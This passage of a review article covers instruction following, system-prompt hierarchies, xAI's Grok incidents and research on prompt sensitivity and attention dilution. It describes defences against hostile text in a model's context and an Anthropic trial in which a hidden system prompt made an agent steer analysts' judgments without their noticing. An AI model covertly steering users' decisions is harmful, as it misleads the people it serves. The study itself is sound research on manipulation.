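These figures measure what a particular group of people liked. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, but contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints more reliably than GPT-3, and on tasks such as summarizing a given text it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It wrote about 25% fewer toxic texts than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

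The training also lowered scores on some public tests, including translation from French. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last step. InstructGPT also sometimes accepted false premises in an instruction or gave long, hedged answers to simple questions. The models are long out of date, but developers still combine demonstrations, preferences and reinforcement learning to train chat models.

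### System prompts and the order of priority

A model that obeys instructions needs a way to handle conflicts between the developer's system prompt and the user's requests. *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior* (Breunig, 2026) explains that a coding agent's system prompt is part of every call to the model, whatever tools or further instructions the software loads, and that it sets the agent's basic behavior, strategies and tone.

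Since the architecture does not enforce any order of priority among instructions, the model has to learn one in training. OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace described a way to teach it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked the developer's system message above the user's messages, and the user's messages above text from tools, such as search results.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes two types of training examples. In the first, the instructions are compatible. A request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish is split into parts placed at different priority levels, and the model is trained to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second, the instructions conflict, and the model is trained to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The distinction is necessary because a model that ignored everything below the system prompt would be useless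 to its users. The ranking also helps protect against hostile text in the context, which can redirect a model.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for its models, now ranks instructions in finer detail. The December 2025 version, to which UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* refers, has levels called root, system, developer and user. Developers and users cannot override the top two levels, which consist mostly of prohibitions. Defaults that anyone can change rank lowest. In an example from OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a user asks the model to roast them. The request outranks a default rule against abusive language, so the model should normally comply.

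According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, explicit instructions override implicit ones at the same level of authority, and the model ignores instructions in untrusted data by default. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the model should follow developers and users except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer.

In its constitution for the Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to treat a developer's instructions roughly like those of a fairly trusted employer, and a user's like those of a fairly trusted adult member of the public. Claude should treat instructions that appear inside a document or search result as information, and does not have to follow them. Both companies let developers restrict and adjust what users can get, within limits each company sets.

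### Two contradictory format rules

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow the published rules for their behavior. They used the simplest case they could construct, with conflicting but harmless instructions that a computer can check. A system prompt might require at least 10 sentences, and the user might then ask for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. The other conflicts concerned language, capital letters, word count, and whether or how often certain words appear.

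The team combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of conflicting rules and put each rule of a pair in the system prompt once, which made 1,200 tests. A response counted as obeying the system prompt only if it fully satisfied that rule, so a text partly in English and partly in French satisfied neither rule. The table shows the percentage of responses that obeyed the rule with priority, and the percentage that obeyed a single rule when nothing conflicted with it.

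| Model | One rule, no conflict | Rule in system prompt | System prompt adds "You must always follow this constraint" | Rules labeled and ranked in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 80.7 |
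| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 75.1 |

The models could follow each rule alone, so inability explains little of the drop. Some of the drop may be reasonable, since many developers would want a user's specific request to override their own general preference for length. But in the fourth column, the system prompt says that the rule always applies, and even there the best model obeyed it less than two thirds of the time.

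In the last column, the prompts label the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and specify which one takes priority. This helped every model a great deal. It worked at least as well in the user's message as in the system prompt, which suggests that clear wording did more than position to make models prioritize a rule. Geng and colleagues note that such labels are often impractical because a developer can't label a request that a user hasn't written yet.

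Much of the outcome depended on what a model tended to write anyway. The team measured this by putting both rules in the user's message with no priority. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of responses that satisfy each rule, the bias is

(R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂)

which runs from −1 to 1. A model that writes a long text 60% of the time, a short one 20% of the time and something in between otherwise has a bias of 0.5 toward long texts. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, more than 10 sentences to fewer than five, and leaving keywords out to putting them in. On word count they disagreed, with Qwen favoring short texts and the smaller Llama long ones. In Bayesian terms, these are priors, and a place in the system prompt was often too little evidence to outweigh them. A developer whose rule matches the model's habits may therefore think that the system prompt is in control when it has hardly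 been tested.

The two GPT-4o models performed best, particularly on language and capitalization, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy. Models seldom pointed out the contradiction, but the cases where they did support this explanation. In those cases, GPT-4o followed the user's rule alone only 0.7% of the time, compared with 38% for Llama-3.1-70B. But training did not solve the problem in general. When the team fine-tuned the smaller Llama on four types of conflict and tested it on the other two, the gains were inconsistent.

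All six models date from 2024, and current models may do much better on the same test. The test covered only a single response and only rules that software can verify. Conflicts over tone are harder to score, and the most public examples came from a commercial product.

### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when users tag it in a post on the social network X. In 2025, two changes to its system prompt altered the topic and tone of those replies within hours, while the underlying model stayed the same. These changes are the closest thing to a natural experiment on system prompts with a mass audience.

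On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The Associated Press and other news organizations collected examples in which users had asked about topics such as baseball or the renaming of a streaming service. In a statement the next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic" and bypassed the company's review process. xAI did not publish the wording of the change or name the person responsible.

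The company restored the bot's normal behavior, began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, and announced stricter reviews and a 24-hour monitoring team. Because the added text is secret, it is unclear which words caused the problem, but the incident shows how an instruction meant for one subject can affect replies about others. A system prompt is in the context of every reply, and Grok often brought up the subject with people who hadn't mentioned it.

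On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted other antisemitic remarks. Because xAI now published its prompts, reporters at The Verge and elsewhere could see that the company had added a line days earlier instructing Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". xAI removed the line on the day of the remarks, deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

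On July 12, xAI gave a fuller explanation and blamed different lines. It said that an update late on July 7 had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. By removing and restoring parts of the prompt, the company identified three lines that it said caused the behavior. The first was a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply. The third was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. xAI apologized, deleted the old code and said that the language model itself was not the cause.

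The instruction to reflect a post's tone would produce a friendly reply in a friendly thread, but xAI said that in a hateful thread it led Grok to give the earlier posts more weight than its own values. The effect of such an instruction depends on text the developer doesn't see in advance, so tests on polite posts would have missed the problem. Grok's replies then became part of the context for later replies in the same thread, so the instruction also affected those replies indirectly.

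xAI's method was sound in principle, because removing one line at a time separates effects that a simple before-and-after comparison mixes up. But it published no data from these trials, and outsiders can't check whether the line that reporters had noticed played a part as well. Nor does the company's statement settle how much the weights contributed. The same three lines might have done little in a model with different training.

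### An agent with a hidden lean

What had happened to Grok was easy to notice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (October 2026) describes a trial of a much less visible use of a system prompt, in which the agent stayed honest but favored one side. In the trial, 50 professional analysts worked on a realistic statistical problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether its advisory program raised productivity, and whether to extend it to all farms or end it.

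The analysts had to make four choices and then a recommendation. Each of the five had two defensible options, listed in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026). For example, an analyst could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs, and could weight every farm equally or in proportion to its production. For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor.

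The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Its system prompt, which the analysts could not see, assigned it these positions. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the prompt also told the agent to remain honest, not to falsify data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent's opinions.

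*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, found that analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time on the four analytical choices, where chance would give 50%. The paper also expresses this as an effect of 72 percentage points, since about 86% of analysts choose option A when the agent favors it and about 14% do when the agent favors B. Coin flips decided which option the agent favored, so the difference can't be due to one option being better or more popular.

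Analysts who already had an opinion switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, according to KIberblick. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The lean on the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Yet the four earlier leans together correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues describe this result as exploratory. If it holds, a system prompt can influence a conclusion through the steps that lead to it, even when its direct argument for that conclusion persuades few people.

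When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Some may have been persuaded and others may have just gone along, but it isn't possible to tell from the study which did which.

The system prompt influenced what the agent wrote, which in turn influenced what the analyst decided. Both effects must have been strong to produce a figure of 86%. Unlike in the format conflicts, no one gave the agent an opposing instruction, so the study shows what a system prompt can do unopposed.

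The trial used only one task, with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan before the results were in, but after 17 participants had started. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, points out that the task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral. She suspects that people are harder to sway on matters they care about, which this trial did not test.

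The agent was not neutral even when the researchers assigned it no positions. It picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Teams that use the same model with its default settings could therefore reach the same judgment and mistake this for independent agreement. However, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious errors in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was also shorter with AI, at 65 minutes instead of 90. The researchers suggest that agents should give the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. A developer could request either in a system prompt.

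## 2023–2026: how much wording and format change the output

Most studies of prompting test each prompt in one wording and assume that another wording with the same meaning would do about as well. Researchers have tested that assumption since 2021. Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's output when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning.

The first results concerned the order of examples in few-shot prompts. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found that some orders of the same examples brought models close to the best results of the time, while others left them at the level of random guessing. This happened with models of every size, and a good order for one model did not carry over to another. *Order Matters* (2025) still found it difficult to identify orders that work in general.

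*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) dealt with a related problem, GPT-3's bias toward certain answers. The model favored answers that were frequent among the examples, appeared near the end of the prompt, or were common words. The paper proposes measuring this bias with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and dividing it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "N/A" gets probabilities of 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative", and a real review gets 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing gives 0.86 and 1.33, which rescale to probabilities of 0.39 for "positive" and 0.61 for "negative". With four examples in the prompt, this correction raised GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news by topic from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation across different sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3.

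### Equivalent formats and paraphrases

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed the layout of prompts but not the wording. They varied capitalization, spacing, separators such as colons, and the numbering of options, and tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, was 76. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

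In one task, the smallest Llama 2 model had to decide whether a passage contained a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. It got 4.3% right when the prompt marked its two parts with "passage:" and "answer:". When a space replaced each colon, it got 82.6% right. Guessing among four options would normally do better than 4.3%, so the colons may have led the model to keep choosing one label that was rarely correct.

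Sclar and colleagues found no format that was good for every model. They compared the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. When one version led by at least two points with one format, the other led by at least two points with a different format 14% of the time. Anyone who compares two models with a single format may therefore pick the wrong model.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, found the same problem with paraphrases. They had GPT-3.5 reword the instructions for 25 tasks, checked the results by hand, and kept about 200 wordings per task. For 14 more tasks, they used other researchers' paraphrases. They tested 20 models on the 39 tasks, with about 6.5 million test cases. The table shows how often two sizes of Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google, succeeded at one task after a single word changed.

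| Instruction | Flan-T5-XL | Flan-T5-large |
|---|---|---|
| Write a word that excludes the letter "{letter}". | 19% | 54% |
| Write a word that lacks the letter "{letter}". | 81% | 12% |

The same edit to a prompt helped one model and hurt another. For 15 of the 25 tasks, two wordings ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. On one task, T0++ ranked first of 11 models with one wording and ninth with another. These pairs were the most extreme among hundreds of wordings, each scored on only 100 samples, so chance probably exaggerates the differences in ranking. But chance can't explain the whole effect, since wording made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks.

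### Measuring prompt sensitivity

The simplest measure is the one Sclar and colleagues used, the spread, which is the highest average score minus the lowest. It depends on how many prompts a researcher tries. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. The standard deviation is less affected by the number of prompts. If m₁ to m_K are the average scores with K wordings and m̄ is their mean, then

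S = √{[(m₁ − m̄)² + … + (m_K − m̄)²] / (K − 1)}

In this invented example, a model answers five questions under four wordings, and 1 marks a correct answer.

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The spread is 0.2 and S is 0.10. Without wording D, both would be zero, even though wordings A, B and C each produce a different set of correct answers. A measure based on averages misses changes in which answers are correct.

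*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks at each question separately. If the model answers a question correctly under a fraction q of the wordings, the variance for that question is q(1 − q). The variance is 0.1875 for question 2, 0.25 for questions 3 and 4, and zero for the other two, so the average is 0.1375. The variance of all 20 entries together is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475. The brittleness score is the average variance per question divided by this total variance, here 0.56. So more than half of the variation comes from the wording, and the rest comes from some questions being harder than others. Without wording D, the score would still be 0.56.

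In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that a single wording was rarely the best or the worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variability for individual examples came from the interaction between the wording and the example.

The right way to measure a model's performance depends on the purpose. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend that a developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product use the model's score with the best wording, and that a company releasing a model use the average over many wordings.

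### The model as a function

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) offer a mathematical account of why prompts with the same meaning can have different effects. They treat the model as a function from h, the vector that represents the prompt at some layer of the network, to log p(y | h), the log-probability of a particular next token y. Two wordings of a prompt give two vectors, h₀ and h₁.

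A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a known point from its value and its rates of change there. Keeping only the first-order term gives

log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log p(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

Each entry of the gradient, written ∇, is the rate at which the log-probability rises as the corresponding number in h increases. The other factor is how far and in what direction the rewording moves the vector. AutoPrompt used the same approximation to rank possible token swaps.

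Suppose that h has only two numbers and the gradient is (0.3, −0.4). A rewording that moves h by (2, 1) changes the log-probability by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which makes y about 1.2 times as probable. A rewording that moves h by (1.2, −1.6) covers a slightly shorter distance but changes the log-probability by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, which makes y about 2.7 times as probable. The second has a larger effect because it moves h in the direction of the gradient. In the first-order approximation, the change can never exceed the product of the two lengths:

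|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log p(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If a model gave equivalent prompts nearly the same vector, this upper bound would be close to zero and the wording would hardly matter. Image classifiers come closer to this. In the one Liu and Chu trained, pictures of the same kind of object mostly moved closer together from layer to layer. By contrast, in Llama-3.2-3B the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not enough to keep the bound from rising. When the researchers forced the two vectors to be equal at one layer, sensitivity fell.

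The account predicts that a paraphrase is riskier the further it moves h. On a set of open-ended instructions, typing errors moved h furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and synonyms moved it least. Liu and Chu attribute this to typos breaking a word into different tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. Reordering the tokens also moved h further than replacing a word with a synonym.

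The bound limits how much the output can change but doesn't predict how much it will. A rewording could move h a long way at right angles to the gradient with almost no effect on the output. The approximation is reliable only for small movements, and a distance of 70 may not be small. Liu and Chu tested models with up to 4 billion weights and considered one output token at a time. Within each model family, though, models with a higher bound tended to score higher on an existing measure of sensitivity.

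### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. One common method compares only the probabilities of the answer options, such as the letters A to D, and ignores what the model would write. Another searches the model's text for an answer in a fixed form. If rewording the prompt leads the model to phrase a correct answer differently, either method can mark it wrong.

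Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 prompt templates for each set. They scored the answers by the usual methods where available, and also had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The average correlation between model rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On math problems, where the usual method already recognized equivalent formulas, the correlation was 0.96 either way.

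Earlier data also suggest that the measured effect of formatting depends on how answers are scored. Sclar and colleagues found that a single formatting change shifted accuracy by at least 5 percentage points in 24% of cases when the output had to begin with the exact answer, but in only 11% when they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options.

Hua and colleagues also had people check 50 questions from each set. For 73% of the questions, the answers under all 12 templates were either all correct or all wrong. The researchers take this as evidence of stability, but it also means the other 27% got a correct answer under some templates and a wrong one under others. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, that share was 48%. As in the invented table, the average can stay steady while many individual answers change.

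Romanou and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two of the leading models of 2025. They altered the prompts of six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the six tests. Padding means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.

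| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 0.00 |

For most of these models, paraphrasing lowered scores by less than one point, which supports Hua and colleagues and fits Liu and Chu's finding that synonyms affect a model less than typos do. GPT-5 is the exception, but it ran with minimal reasoning, so its usual settings might give a better result. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied up the language, which could make the questions easier.

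The losses from typos are harder to dismiss because checks by people and by a model found that nearly all the altered prompts still contained the information needed to answer. But the models had to reply with a letter, so some of the loss may still come from the answer format. A single change of any type altered the ranking of six openly available models in 63% of cases. By the brittleness score, changes to the prompt accounted for about half of the variation in most of these models and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude. Because the team ran each prompt only once, these shares also include some random variation.

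The largest of the 2026 studies used a model to judge every answer, so rigid matching can't explain its results. For *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind the Bayesian account), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, making 132,000 prompts with the originals. Qwen-plus answered them all, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with a higher average score across their 11 versions also had more consistent scores. A straight line relating the average to the standard deviation explained 70% of the variation.

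The team calls this a scaling law, but part of it follows from arithmetic. If ten versions score 90 and one scores 20, the low score reduces the average from 90 to 84 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 21. Scores near 100 also have little room to vary. The variants weren't all equivalent either, since some deliberately added irrelevant background or made the instruction vaguer. The study shows that quality varies with the prompt, but it can't isolate the effect of wording.

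*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) illustrates both sides of the dispute. It tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 on medical questions, and they mostly coped with synonyms but often failed when sentences were rearranged. In one example, the prompt describes a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest, and asks for a diagnosis in a fixed format. The model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original prompt. When the vocabulary changed, it gave the same diagnosis in the wrong format, which a rigid scoring program might count as a wrong answer. When the sentence structure changed, it diagnosed pulmonary edema, which is wrong under any scoring method.

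Newer models can also be sensitive to wording when a task leaves room for interpretation. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models a table of gene statistics and asked for the top 20 genes in two similar wordings. The overlap between the two lists (the number of genes on both divided by the number on either) was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini 3 and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. One wording put more emphasis on statistical significance and the other on the size of the effect, so Gemini may have responded to a real difference. Claude's consistency does not show that its answers were good, since in another ranking task each of its answers contained 20 gene names that were not in the table.

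### What makes models less sensitive

Larger models are often less sensitive to how a prompt is written. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, had three sizes of Qwen3 rank passages by their relevance to a search query, using ten paraphrases of the instruction. Ranking quality, scored from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 across the paraphrases for the smallest model and from 0.69 to 0.73 for the largest. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also found that sensitivity fell as models grew. It fell further when the prompt contained worked examples, and almost all instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than their base models.

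Larger models aren't always less sensitive to prompt wording. Sadrieh cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 for the smallest Llama 2 chat model to 0.156 for the largest. Large models also remain vulnerable to typos, as the results for Claude and GPT-5 show.

Choi then fine-tuned each Qwen3 model on the ranking task with a single instruction, either a short one or one that defined relevance in detail. Choi tested the models on the same ten paraphrases, none of which had appeared in training. The table gives S, the standard deviation across paraphrases.

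| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Fine-tuning cut sensitivity by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. The largest model was not very sensitive to begin with, and its sensitivity did not change by a statistically reliable amount under either of two training instructions. The difference between the two instructions was reliable, however, and a third instruction, which like the second defined relevance in detail, gave much the same result as the second. Detailed training instructions may make a large model depend on their wording, but three instructions are too few to establish this. Gemma-2-9B showed a weaker difference in the same direction, and Mistral-7B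 showed none.

Choi's results also depended on the scoring method. On a second task, judging whether a product matches a search, fine-tuning with one instruction raised S from 0.0121 to 0.0171 when Qwen3-8B wrote its answer freely. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two possible labels, S rose only from 0.0136 to 0.0138. The model wrote a valid label more than 99% of the time, so formatting errors can't explain the difference.

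A more direct approach is to train a model on many wordings of each instruction. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the weights, at least two wordings produced changes in opposite directions, and averaging these changes canceled about a fifth of their total size. His methods, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, resolve such conflicts before each update. Suppose three wordings produce changes of +0.5, +0.4 and −0.3 to one weight. Ordinary training applies the average, +0.2. Prompt-TIES drops the negative change because most are positive, and applies the average of the other two, +0.45. It also ignores very small changes. Prompt-DARE instead drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

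When training could adjust all of a model's weights, these methods nearly halved the variance for individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Training on more wordings alone gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably make individual answers more stable. Neither did two established methods that reward a model for treating different wordings alike.

Users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can change how they prompt it. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* used software to rewrite prompts with specialist terms and explicit directions, such as "validate function parameters" instead of "check the inputs". This reduced the variation in scores on programming tasks by 40.7%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped much less. When Romanou and colleagues tried it with Claude Opus 4.5, the average loss from word-level changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

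### From accuracy to topic and tone

Nearly all of this evidence is about accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. Sclar and colleagues measured only accuracy, though they point out that researchers could measure the spread of formality, toxicity or text length in the same way.

The same mechanism should apply to topic and tone, because a rewording changes the probabilities of all possible next tokens, including those that make a text formal or cheerful, and Liu and Chu's bound applies to any token. The effects may differ in size, however. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 and a wrong one 0.49, a tiny shift can make the wrong answer more likely. Formality builds up over hundreds of tokens, and many different texts are equally formal, so small shifts may average out. They may also grow, because the first few words influence everything that follows.

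A judge that ignores phrasing is suitable for scoring a science question, because "B" and "It's B, obviously!" are equally correct. Someone who wants a formal reply, though, cares about the phrasing. Hua and colleagues showed that the templates had little effect on average accuracy, but they did not design their judge to detect changes in style.

Some of the tests are closer to the task of controlling what a model writes. In Mizrahi and colleagues' word-writing task, the model had to obey a constraint, and small changes to the prompt's wording had large effects, but the models date from 2023 or earlier. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested what models choose when there is no correct answer. One prompt described rain starting to fall on an unframed watercolor and on a healthy dog in a waterproof coat, and asked which the model would deal with first. Across 262 such prompts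 and four models, paraphrasing caused no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living subject first. The paraphrases kept to a fixed template, so freer rewording could still make a difference.

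## 2024–2026: how long a prompt's influence lasts

Most of the tests described so far end after a single reply, but developers expect a system prompt to govern a whole conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) reported that a persona set by a system prompt drifted within a few rounds of dialogue, although the whole prompt was still in the context. They attributed the drift to fading attention, with the network giving less weight to the system prompt as the conversation grows. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) object in *Persistent Personas?* that two models were talking to each other in this test, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effect the models had on each other.

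### Attention dilution

Attention works as a weighted average. For each new token, the network computes a score sⱼ for every token j in the context, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / Σₖ e^(sₖ)

Under uniform attention all the scores are equal, so all tokens have the same weight. After t further tokens, a prompt of P tokens then holds the share

P / (P + t)

A 50-token prompt holds 10% of the attention at t = 450 and 1% at t = 4,950.

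Real models give some tokens more attention than others. Suppose each of the P prompt tokens has ten times the weight of each of the t other tokens. The prompt's share of attention is then 10P / (10P + t). For a 50-token prompt, that is 53% at t = 450 and 9% at t = 4,950. The extra weight delays the dilution but can't stop it unless the weight keeps growing with the context. In general, if the highest and lowest attention scores differ by at most Δ, the prompt's share is at most P × e^Δ / (P + t).

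Xiang extended this argument to a network of L layers, where a prompt can also act by relay. Tokens that follow the prompt absorb information from it in one layer, and later tokens attend to those tokens in the next. Xiang proved that relay adds only logarithmic factors, so the prompt's direct effect on the internal state is at most a constant times P × (log t)^(L−1) / t.

This bound is too loose to be informative at the lengths Xiang measured. In the early layers of the trained Pythia-160m, the median Δ is 17 or more, and e¹⁷ is about 24 million, so for a 50-token prompt the limit on the share falls below 100% only after more than a billion tokens. The theorem shows that the direct effect must eventually vanish, but how fast it fades in practice has to be measured.

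### The prompt offset

Let x and x′ be two prompts, c a text that follows both, and h(x, c, t) the network's internal state at the t-th token of that text. The prompt offset is the distance between the two states:

δ(t) = ‖h(x′, c, t) − h(x, c, t)‖

The text c is human-written and the same for both prompts, so only the prompts can cause a difference.

The main test used 400 pairs of prompts, which were either sentences differing in one word, paraphrases, English sentences with their French translations, or unrelated sentences. Each pair was combined with eight Wikipedia passages. In trained Pythia and Qwen models, the part of the offset common to all eight passages shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the text length and α was between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers. At α = 0.6, making the text ten times as long reduces this common part to about a quarter, compared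 with a tenth under pure dilution (α = 1).

A bigger difference between prompts produced a bigger offset, but the offset didn't last longer. In the last layer measured in Pythia-160m, α was 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for a single changed word. The offset between paraphrases faded somewhat more slowly, with an α of 0.59. Training made the decay faster. In the deeper layers of untrained networks, α was only about 0.2 to 0.5. Relay carried most of the late offset in those networks, and training weakened relay within about the first billion tokens.

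All the trained models in these measurements were small base models, with at most 1.5 billion weights. Xiang leaves open whether the decay differs in larger models or in models trained on dialogue.

Marklová and colleagues measured the fading in token probabilities instead of internal states, by rescoring the same 100-token poems under different prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the request for a poem with a request to rate it shifted the probability of the token at position x by about

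0.0427 × e^(−0.0083x) + 0.0016

on average. They fitted this curve to positions 10 to 100, over which the shift falls from 0.041 to 0.020. An exponential curve eventually falls much faster than a power law, but 100 tokens are too few to tell which is right. The lasting part of the shift is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.0165.

The shift caused by a rating prompt approached the smaller shift caused by a reworded request in three of the five models, but not in Gemma-2-9B or Qwen2.5-7B. Those two are instruction-tuned, but instruction tuning alone doesn't explain the difference, because the shifts also converged in Mistral-7B, which is instruction-tuned too.

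### What survives in the text

When a model writes freely, the text it has already written can maintain a feature of the prompt after the prompt's direct effect has faded. This is probably why the prompt's language was still recognizable around the 512th token in Xiang's test of free writing, while a changed detail, a paraphrase or a genre was not. A detail such as the day of the week can drop out of the text as soon as the subject changes.

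The result for genre is less certain because the classifier saw only how often each token occurred in a window of 32 tokens for Qwen and 8 for Pythia. Even a person might need more than eight tokens to tell a news report from a story.

Small direct effects may also add up. If an influence shrinks as 1/t, its sum over tokens 100 to 1,000 is about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, and its sum over tokens 1,000 to 10,000 is the same. Xiang points out that the theorem therefore doesn't rule out a cumulative influence on a long text, though it doesn't show that there is one.

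### More attention to the prompt

If dilution weakens a prompt, extra attention should restore some of its influence. Xiang tested this by adding

s × log(n / P)

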